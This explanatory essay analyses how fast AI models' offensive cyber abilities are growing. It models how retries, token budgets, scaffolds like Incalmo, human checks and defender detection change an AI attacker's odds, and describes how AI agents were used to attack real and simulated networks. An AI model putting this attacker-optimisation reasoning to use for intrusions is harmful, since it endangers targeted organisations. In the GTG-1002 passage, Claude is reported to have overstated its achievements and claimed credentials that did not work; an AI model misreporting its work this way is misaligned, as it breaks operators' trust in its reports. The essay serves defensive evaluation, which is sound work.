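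In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February figure did not depend on any one model.

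Other researchers found similar rates using different tasks. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reported a doubling time of roughly 5 months across five cyber benchmarks, with a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. The horizons are hard to compare across these projects because the tasks, token limits and success thresholds differ.

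Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose so far above AISI's trend that the suite could no longer measure them properly. To locate a model's 80% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks long enough that the model fails a fair share of them. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the two models had almost no failures on its six longest. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of these, and it solved that one every time once AISI removed the token cap. The models' horizons may lie somewhat or far beyond 12 hours, so the upper error bars on AISI's estimates are very wide. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

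The token cap also affects the trend in time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, gives new estimates at two budgets. For the leading models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

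Even the slower of these rates is much faster than 4.7 months, or about 143 days, at the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. The mid-2026 figures cover a shorter and more recent period, so the gap alone does not show that progress sped up after February. The 14-hour horizon is also partly an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described in May.

A token cap makes success fall with task length even for an agent that never makes a mistake, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, and millions on a task that takes an hour. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, many failures on tasks of a few hours may be due to the cap. But the cap cannot be the whole explanation, because making it 20 times as large extended the horizon only about sevenfold. The number of tokens needed grew roughly in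 proportion to task length, or somewhat more slowly, so the horizon should have grown at least twentyfold if nothing else had limited it.

As of late October 2026, AISI's list of posts included no newer post devoted to cyber time horizons. In its December report on Zero Energy, the institute called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If one model never solves a range and its successor always does, that is evidence of a jump, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

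### How shrinking risks lengthen horizons

As with steps, if the hazard is constant throughout a task, halving it doubles the length of task an agent can handle. If developers halve the hazard at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. This applies at any success rate, which may be why METR found almost identical doubling times for its 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days.

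Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a risk of failure of about 1.4% per minute. Each halving of that risk would double the horizon, so four halvings would bring the risk below 0.1% and the horizon to 256 minutes. The model's success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 43% to 66%, 81%, 90% and then 95%. At AISI's February rate, the four doublings would take about 19 months.

How much a lower hazard lengthens the horizon depends on why the estimated κ is below 1, which is unresolved. If the cause is a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, halving every hazard doubles the horizon. If the hazard falls during each task, with κ = 0.6, halving it at every moment multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and a cut of only 34% is enough to double it. The same trend in horizons could therefore reflect quite different rates of improvement in the models.

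Neither formula implies that the risk must keep falling by a fixed proportion. AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model of past results and does not offer it as a forecast.

### From a horizon to a cyber range

A horizon measured on narrow tasks is an unreliable guide to the chance of completing The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, because the horizon depends on the token budget. With different budgets, AISI obtained 80% horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours for the leading models of mid-2026. Assuming a constant hazard, the shorter horizon gives an 11% chance of completing the range and the longer one gives 73%. Runs on the range may use up to 100 million tokens, twice the larger budget used to obtain the horizons, and AISI saw no model finish it with a budget below 30 million.

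The calculation also depends on whether the range counts as one long task or many short ones. With the same 14-hour horizon but a κ of 0.6, the success rate would be 76% if the range were a single 20-hour task. It would be 33% if the range were 32 separate tasks of about 38 minutes each, because the agent would face the higher early risk at the start of every task. Ord's original rule, which assumes a constant hazard, gives 73% either way. Measuring tasks in human time was supposed to stop the result from depending on how evaluators divide an attack, but it doesn't when the hazard varies.

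Neither reading fits a range exactly. An agent that moves to a new machine meets new software and obstacles, as it would in a fresh task, but it also carries over what it has learned, including any mistakes. A 12-hour narrow task may consist of a single difficult problem, while the 20 hours on The Last Ones are spread over dozens of mostly smaller problems that the agent has to connect. Two models can therefore score similarly on narrow tasks but get different distances along the chain, as GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did.

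AISI does not use its cyber ranges to estimate time horizons, because in May it had only two. With a dozen ranges of different lengths, each timed with human experts, it could plot success against length for whole attacks and see whether success falls faster on them than on narrow tasks.

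## How do retries, better tools and human help raise the odds?

The product rule treats a failed step as the end of the attempt, but an agent can often try again. If each try at a step succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ. The agent therefore gets past the step with chance

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 80%, one retry raises this chance to 96%, and two raise it to 99.2%.

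### Retrying a step or the whole run

An agent with 80% reliability at each of ten steps finishes 11% of its runs. If it makes two runs from the beginning, it finishes at least one about 20% of the time. If it can instead retry each failed step once and carry on from there, it finishes about 66% of the time.

| Tries allowed | Whole runs: at least one finishes | Tries at each step: the run finishes |
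|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 29% | 92% |
| 5 | 43% | 99.7% |

A step retry repeats only the step that failed, while a second run has to repeat the steps that the first run completed and can fail at any of them. The two approaches take a similar number of tries here. With one retry per step, the agent makes about ten tries on average, and two whole runs take about nine in total because most runs end early. An attacker would need ten whole runs to beat the 66% success rate that one retry per step gives.

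Allowing one retry squares a step's failure rate. A step that fails 5% of the time would then fail 0.25% of the time, a larger reduction than halving the rate four times. On a chain of 32 equally reliable steps, an agent that finishes 30% of its runs would finish about 96% if it could retry every failed step once.

Extra retries are unlikely to produce a gain that large on a cyber range, because per-step reliability already includes the agent's own retries within a step. The remaining failures are those the agent's retries did not fix, and more retries of the same kind may not fix them either.

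### When a second try helps

The retry formula holds only if the agent notices that it has failed, can undo the damage, and does not fail again for the same reason.

In the ten-step example, an agent that notices only half of its failures gets past each step 88% of the time with one retry. It finishes the chain 28% of the time, compared with 66% if it noticed every failure. Failures are fairly easy to notice in network attacks, because a command often produces an error message or a visible result. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, as in coding, mathematics and cyber tasks. On a benchmark of health questions, where models get little feedback of this kind, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit.

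A retry cannot undo a fatal error, such as crashing a machine that the agent needs. Evaluators can rebuild a simulated network before the next run, but an attacker can't rebuild a victim's network. Repeated attempts are also riskier when someone is watching the network.

Retries help less when repeated failures share a cause, even if the agent notices every failure and can undo it. Suppose the agent lacks necessary knowledge at 10% of steps and always fails there, but fails only at random on the rest. It might still complete 80% of steps on the first try. But retries cannot raise its average reliability above 90% per step, or its chance of finishing ten steps above 35%.

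However, a new run does not always start from nothing. In tests of AI agents on a set of attack challenges, described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. If an earlier attack leaves a way into a network open, a second attack is closer to retrying a step than to starting a new run. Evaluators therefore have to reset a test network between runs if they want to treat the runs as independent.

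### What more tokens buy

A larger token budget gives an agent room for retries, but also for work that the task requires. AISI found that longer tasks needed more tokens even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. On The Last Ones, AISI saw progress continue up to the 100-million-token limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a broader test that the institute ran with Irregular. Each organisation gave models a subset of its private cyber tasks and much larger budgets than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra budget than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

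In these tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of just over five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

If an agent has a 5% chance of success with 2 million tokens, 50 million tokens would cover 25 such attempts, and at least one would succeed 72% of the time if the attempts were independent. If the success rate rose only to 30%, many failures would have to share a cause. A likely cause is that tasks differ in difficulty, so extra tokens let the agent solve a few more tasks, but it still fails the hardest ones however often it tries.

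An attacker can use the same number of tokens on one long run or several short ones. On The Last Ones, one run of 100 million tokens is clearly better than ten runs of 10 million, because models have needed 30 million to finish. Short runs are useful only if each has enough tokens to reach the end.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity. Parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the effects of a model's earlier actions persist. Network attacks are tasks of this second kind, although the main experiment did not include cyber tasks. Letting a model submit more than one answer within a run improved scores on all five main benchmarks.

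AISI says the samples behind the March results were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the researchers could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### The price of a success

For an attacker who can retry cheaply, the success rate matters less than the cost of each success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, so if a run costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average.

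Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement between machines and use of a known weakness | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as "practically solved", since many attackers could afford the cost. The model succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost over four times as much. These costs are rough. A 4.16% success rate is about what one success in 24 runs would give, in which case a second success would have halved the $965 cost per success.

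On the second challenge, successful runs cost far less than the average run because they stop at the goal, while failed runs may continue to their limit. An attacker could save money by capping the spending on each run. If every success came within the first $10, a $10 cap would reduce the cost per success from $965 to under $240. But a cap that is too low would stop runs that were about to succeed. AISI and Irregular found both effects on difficult challenges, where the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget per run increased.

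A 10% success rate can therefore be enough for an attacker who retries. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 costs $85. At that price, an attacker with a 10% chance per run would spend $850 per success on average. Seven runs would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 22 runs, costing $1,870, would give about a 90% chance.

Those odds assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the agent always defeats one network in ten and never defeats the other nine. Its average success rate is still 10%, but repeated runs against one of the nine would never succeed. An attacker who tried a different network each time would still succeed in about a tenth of the attempts, at the same expected cost per success as if the runs were independent. That figure can be badly wrong for an attacker who wants a particular network.

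Irregular limits its argument in a similar way. The measure suits attackers who have many possible targets, can repeat their attempts and suffer little when they fail. It doesn't suit a state-backed group trying to enter one sensitive system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders or close the route. Irregular also treats a score of zero as a likely limit of ability, provided that the evaluators report how much they spent, because a failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence than a failure after $2.

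Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) also call for evaluations that take cost into account in *Beyond Success Rate*. They point out that tests of security agents commonly measure peak offensive ability under generous budgets, while AISI worries that many budgets are too small. Plotting success against cost would address both concerns, because readers could find the result for whatever budget they consider realistic.

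### Once in five runs, or five times out of five

For an agent with end-to-end success probability P, the chance of at least one success in k runs, often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. The chance that every run succeeds, often written pass^k, is Pᵏ. The two measures can differ widely for the same agent.

| Chance that one run finishes (P) | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five |
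|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Success in at least one of several attempts describes what a patient attacker can achieve against a network that nobody is actively defending. Success on every attempt matters more to someone who has only one chance, or to a company that wants an agent to test its defences regularly.

On a chain of 32 equal steps, an agent needs about 93.8% reliability per step for an even chance of at least one success in five runs, and about 99.6% for an even chance of success in all five. Succeeding in all five therefore requires a per-step failure rate about 14 times lower.

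### Voting on a million moves

An agent that can't tell whether a try worked can use voting instead of retries. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, far more steps than any cyber range requires.

As in the *LEAD* experiments, they called the model separately for each move and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Each call supplied the winning strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position it would produce, which the next call then used. If a single answer is right with chance p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with chance

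pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that answered once per move and got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes before choosing a move would cut the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the system would solve the whole puzzle correctly about 99.9% of the time. The system finished without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers.

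Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one and errors are mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested for independence by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, which tended to come from confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Independence can also fail completely, as when GPT-5.2 kept voting for the same wrong move in Checkers Jumping.

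Voting can substitute for knowing whether a step worked, but it also takes more attempts. In the example of ten steps at 80%, requiring a lead of two votes raises reliability to 94% per step and takes about 2.9 answers on average. Retrying once after each noticed failure raises it to 96% and takes an average of 1.2 tries.

An attack differs from the puzzle in more important ways. The researchers gave the model a strategy that worked from every position it would meet. They also knew in advance what counted as one step, and the model could see the whole puzzle. An intruder has to discover the layout of a network, choose a route and decide what to try next, often with false or missing information. Many different commands may be correct, so votes on commands don't match as neatly as votes on puzzle moves. And if a step needs a method the model doesn't know, most of its votes will be wrong.

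The experiment does show that mediocre per-step reliability is enough to complete a million steps if someone supplies the plan and errors can be corrected at each step with little extra work. Incalmo, a tool for attacking test networks, supplies some of the planning and some of the error correction.

### What happens when software carries out the steps

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, a layer between a language model and a network. The model chooses broad actions, such as searching part of the network or moving to another machine, and Incalmo's programs turn them into working commands. Anthropic reports that none of six models completed an attack on any of ten simulated networks without Incalmo. With it, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

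The November 2025 version of *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each. It compares the Incalmo system with the best of the earlier systems, in which the model writes its own commands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network, with 75 minutes per attempt. An attempt counted as successful if the system captured at least one critical asset, such as a database or an important machine.

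| Networks out of 40 | Model writes its own commands | Model with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 3 | 37 |
| Success in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Every critical asset captured, over all attempts | 0 | 9 |

Incalmo's success rate varied widely between networks. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks, in some attempts on nine, and in none on three. If every network had the same success rate and the attempts were independent, succeeding at least once on 37 networks would imply a rate of about 40% per attempt. At that rate, Incalmo would be expected to succeed in all five attempts on fewer than one of the 40 networks.

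More attempts would probably not have helped with those three. Singer and colleagues traced the failures to one gap in the model's planning. The networks had to be searched from both outside and inside, and the model did not seem to understand that the two searches could give different results.

The paper found that the systems without Incalmo failed in several ways. In a sample of networks, between 47% and 90% of the best system's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and between 6% and 41% were relevant but carried out with incorrect commands. In one place, the paper describes this second range as a share of the relevant tasks only, which would imply a much higher reliability. A wrong command at one machine could also hide every weakness beyond that machine. The systems also used fragile ways to control the machines they had taken over, and filled the model's working record with unimportant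 output. One command returned over 30,000 characters of file locations.

### Reliability or missing knowledge?

Incalmo supplies knowledge to the model through programs that draw on a library of known weaknesses and ready-made exploits, so the model doesn't have to write its own. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones.

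The models lacked some knowledge, but they also could not combine correct steps. Singer and colleagues tested a version that replaced the broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, which mirrored the commands in Incalmo's library. The models could still consult Incalmo's record of the network and its suggestions for possible routes, but none of the ten succeeded on any of ten networks.

Compounding is one explanation. Suppose an attack takes eight broad tasks, each made up of six smaller actions, and the model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. If it has to choose all 48 actions, it finishes 0.6% of its attacks. If it chooses only the eight broad tasks and software reliably does the rest, it finishes 43%, because it makes fewer decisions at the same reliability.

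In another test, the researchers replaced Incalmo's ordinary programs with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. When language models carried out all five kinds of task, the system failed on all three networks tested. When a language model carried out only one kind, the system could succeed on all three networks, depending on the kind. Multiplying moderate success rates together would give this result. If a language model succeeds at each kind of task half the time and an attack needs one of each, the chance of finishing is 50% with one replacement and 3% with five. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 97% with one replacement and 15% with five.

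The test used only three networks, so it can't rule out other causes, such as the limit of ten interactions per task. Still, the two tests together suggest that Incalmo helped partly by supplying knowledge and partly by making the model's chain shorter and its steps more reliable, though they don't show how much each contributed. To measure the effect of reliability alone, researchers would have to give both systems the same methods and broad tasks, and change only how often the software carried them out correctly.

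On nine of ten networks, small models with the Incalmo layer did better than large models without it, so the layer mattered more than the model. But some weaknesses remained. In one attempt, Claude Haiku 3.5 took over the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes because it did not detect that it had already succeeded.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. In 2026, newer models completed long attacks on AISI's ranges with a plain scaffold and standard tools, so they now do much of the work that Incalmo did for earlier models. But AISI's networks are different, and nobody has published a test of the newest models on these 40 networks with and without Incalmo.

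### What people add

Most attackers do not hand everything over to an agent. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI on how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had access to AI models and half did not.

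AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed whole attacks. Of the study's three attack chains, almost nobody completed the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so even the 18-point gain is only suggestive.

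AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. A gain at the first steps barely raises end-to-end success if a later bottleneck step stays close to 0%. RAND therefore recommends that researchers measure the bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks. Refusals slowed people down, and half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

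In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People gave simple instructions, using no real security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding, which takes no hacking skill. The comparison doesn't show whether people had held the earlier models back, because RAND both used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them answer questions in a chat.

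Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign by GTG-1002, a group Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to Anthropic's summary.

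The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack and the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its findings carefully.

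Such checks reveal when a step has failed, which must be known before the step can be retried. Suppose an agent completes each step with 95% reliability and a task has 30 steps. Alone, the agent finishes 21% of its runs. If a person checks its work after every six steps, catches any failure and has the agent redo those six steps once, the chance of finishing rises to about 70%. This takes only five checks, and the person doesn't carry out any of the steps.

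People can raise the odds further by taking over the steps where the agent is most likely to fail. In a chain of 32 steps that each have a 95% chance of success, a person who guaranteed the success of any five would raise end-to-end success only from 19% to 25%. If those five steps each had a 50% chance of success and the other 27 each had a 99% chance, the same help would raise end-to-end success from 2% to 76%.

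Anthropic did not measure how much the reviews improved GTG-1002's results, and some of the reviews were decisions about risk rather than checks for mistakes. Anthropic also can't see what the group did with other tools. If "a handful" means three to five, the group broke into 10–17% of its targets, but nobody outside the group knows how many attempts that took. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without human guidance, so an attacker who uses the newest models may need people more for choosing targets and deciding which risks to take than for catching mistakes.

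## How do detection and active defence change the odds?

So far, a run has ended early only when the attacker failed a step or ran out of budget. On a defended network, it can also end when a defender notices the intruder and shuts them out. If defenders have a 3% chance of doing this at each of 32 steps, even an attacker who never makes a mistake finishes 0.97³² of runs, or about 38%.

Detection adds a risk at each step that compounds with the risk of error. An attacker with 98% reliability per step finishes about 52% of 32-step attacks when nobody is watching. If defenders also have a 3% chance per step of stopping the attack, the completion rate falls to about 20%.

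### The cost of trying again

Retries look much less attractive on a watched network. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 30% of the time, ends with the attacker's removal 3% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing, so the attacker can try again. Write a for the chance that a try succeeds and d for the chance that defenders end the run during it. Tries that change nothing drop out of the calculation, because the attacker repeats them until one of the other two outcomes occurs. With unlimited retries, the chance of passing the step is

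a / (a + d)

Here the chance of passing each step is 0.30/0.33, or 91%, so the chance of passing all 32 steps is only about 5%. Without detection, d is zero and the same attacker always finishes.

The table gives end-to-end success over 32 steps, calculated from this formula.

| Chance that one try succeeds (a) | Nobody watching | Defenders end the run on 1% of tries | Defenders end the run on 3% of tries |
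|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 59% | 21% |
| 90% | 100% | 70% | 35% |

The chance of finishing a given number of steps depends only on the ratio of a to d, so an attacker who is three times as likely to succeed on each try can face three times the risk per try and still finish as often. When nobody is watching and retries carry no penalty, a low success rate per try only makes an attack slower and more expensive. Under detection, it also means that fewer attacks finish, because an unreliable attacker needs more tries and each one gives defenders another chance to act. If nobody interferes, 32 steps take about 107 tries on average at 30% success per try, and about 36 at 90%.

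Whole runs are also harder to repeat once defenders are alert. Prinos and Brush (2026) discovered this by accident in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They work for the security company Horizon3.ai and repeatedly ran its automated attack product against an eight-machine test network. The network used Microsoft Defender XDR, commercial software that watches machines for signs of attack and can respond without human approval. In early trials, alerts from previous runs built up until the software rated the machines as high-risk, and its automatic response cut several later runs short. To get usable results, the researchers had to clear the alerts between runs, which an outside attacker could not normally do.

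Five independent runs, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 41% chance of at least one success. If each failed run alerted the defenders and halved the next run's chance, five runs would have only an 18% chance, and further runs would never raise it above 19%.

### From an alert to a response

The hazard d is the chance that defenders notice the attacker multiplied by the chance that they then act effectively and in time, because an alert alone does not stop an attack.

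The chances of detection and prevention can be very different. In Prinos and Brush's baseline tests, before they switched on additional protections, Defender detected 96–100% of the recorded attack events but prevented only 0–3%. The detection figure may be too high because they matched attack events to alerts by machine and time, and with about 207,000 alerts in the study, some matches may be coincidences. One rule for catching credential theft, which they switched on later, fired 55 times, mostly on harmless system activity. The prevention figure may be too low because they had turned off Microsoft's cloud-based protection to keep conditions stable.

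False alarms help explain why people fail to act on real ones. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which came from real attacks.

Tests on real organisations show the same gap. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two simulated attacks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed in August 2026. One organisation stopped the initial intrusion, and the testers could continue only by starting from an assumed foothold. The other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. The testers eventually took over both networks.

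When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event.

Speed also matters, because defenders don't observe everything continuously. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated defence system that examines recent activity in cycles. An action that starts and finishes between two cycles may leave no trace, and the system can't learn that a response has failed until at least the next cycle. *BlueSTAR* cites an average of 29 minutes for an intruder to get from the first machine to a second, and a fastest time of 27 seconds.

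If the risk of removal rises with hours spent in the network, faster models are more likely to finish. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, the hardened range, in every run, with no defenders watching. If defenders had a 2% chance per hour of ending a run, a run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length, 15.4 hours, would escape interruption 73% of the time. A run of GPT-6 Astra's median length, 42.6 hours, would do so only 42% of the time.

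A response also has to keep the attacker out. In one of Boboila and colleagues' tests, a rule-based defender kept ending the session of an attacker who held a stolen credential, and the attacker kept logging back in. Such a response is equivalent to a failed try that the attacker can repeat, so it does not count towards d. In the example with 30% success per try, if only half of the detections removed the attacker for good, end-to-end success would rise from 5% to 21%.

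### Several layers of defence

The product rule also helps defenders, because several imperfect layers can together stop most attacks. If an attack has to pass three independent layers and each stops 70% of the attacks that reach it, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of attacks get through. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends layered defences against AI-enabled attacks, along with prompt patching and better detection.

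The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 10% of the time a shared flaw, such as one stolen administrator password, disables all three layers. Then 12% of attacks get through instead of 2.7%. A fourth layer with the same flaw would reduce this only to 11%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%. The benefit of retries is limited in the same way when every failure shares a cause.

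Layers also don't stop an attacker who takes a route around them. If a second route to the same database has only one layer, an attacker who finds it gets through 30% of the time, however many layers protect the main route. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an account of an earlier simulated attack, criticises an organisation for relying too heavily on software that monitors individual machines and having too little protection on the network between them.

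### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

On two simulated networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags. The defence was either a single agent on one machine, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent controlling the whole network.

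| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defending agent on one machine achieved little because the attacker had other routes. On the small network, the agent secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker went through another with the same weakness. On the large network, the agent protected one of ten similar web servers in one test. In another, it protected a database that the attacker never reached anyway.

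The perfect defensive scores look less impressive because, on the large network, the agents blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. That keeps intruders out, but it would also stop a company from working. Boboila and colleagues address this problem by scoring a defence on the disruption it causes as well as on the attacker's progress.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more complex exercises from a company that supplies military and government ranges. They gave each defender full documentation of the network, administrative passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had to discover the internal network for itself.

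In a simulated company network with no defender present, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it compromised 6 and needed more than 12 hours, but it still gained control of the network. The defender had changed the passwords but left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker recovered the new passwords from the records of that system, which was meant to reveal the attack.

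The smaller defender noticed the attacker on this network in about 20 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for Opus 4.6. But the smaller defender misdirected many of its actions, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

In the other exercise, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model put some protections in the wrong places, and the researchers credit most of its success to strong passwords and other safeguards the network already had.

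The size of these effects is uncertain because each defended condition had only one session. In another undefended session on the company network, the attacker also took over only 6 machines, after some workstations crashed. On the other exercise, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all 16 machines, while the defended sessions each lasted less than seven hours. Its first undefended session there lasted just over four hours and yielded only 3 machines, so it is more accurate to say that the defenders reduced the count from 3 to 0 than from 16 to 0.

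The paper's headline claim is that defenders cut attacker success to 0–55%. That range excludes the tests on single machines, where the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags against defenders, and the company network where the smaller defender made no difference. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company.

In September 2026, Boboila and colleagues tested their own defence against seven attack chains on two live ranges. The defence combines fixed rules, which respond quickly to known threats, with a language model that looks for patterns across machines and over time. In one attack, the warning signs were too ambiguous for a fixed rule, and the rules alone lost all five flags, while the combined system kept them all. The combined system also dealt with the attacker who kept logging back in, by restricting the stolen credential instead of repeatedly ending the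 session.

The study's attacker works through an ordered list of fallbacks and cannot see the defender's tools or methods. An attacker who studied the defence and adapted to it might do better, but the study leaves that case to future work.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026), another test of an Opus 4.6 attacker against AI defenders, comes close to measuring d, the quantity that matters for a model of this kind. It records the time from the attacker's first observable action to its first detection. Combined with the time from detection to removal, such data would let evaluators estimate d instead of assuming it.

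### What the leading models have not faced

AISI's scores on The Last Ones correspond to d = 0, because no one defends the range. AISI notes that the test does not penalise models for actions that would trigger security alerts. It recorded the alerts but left them out of the scores. If defenders had a 3% chance of ending the run at each step, the newer Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint, which finished 6 of 10 runs, would be expected to finish about 2 of 10.

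That is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured d for these models. Their behaviour on the range may also be a poor guide to d. An agent that isn't penalised for triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, so it may trigger more than it would if it had to be careful.

Automated protection made Zero Energy's network partly defended, but Help Net Security notes that neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. The Astra models therefore showed that they could get through or around static protections, but they did not have to finish before a defender could investigate an alert and isolate a machine. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any responding team. In the formula, avoiding detection lowers d, while outpacing defenders means needing fewer or quicker tries.

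Progress on these two abilities may be uneven. Evasion was the only one of Irregular's three single-skill scores that barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, going from 51% to 52%. A model can become more dangerous on a monitored network without getting better at evasion if it needs fewer tries. In the earlier table, raising success per try from 60% to 90% increases the share of attacks that finish from 21% to 35%, with d unchanged.

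However, the evasion score cannot be used in place of d. The score is an average over separate challenges, some of which may be easy for Astra and others nearly impossible. An attack may also require evasion once, many times or not at all.

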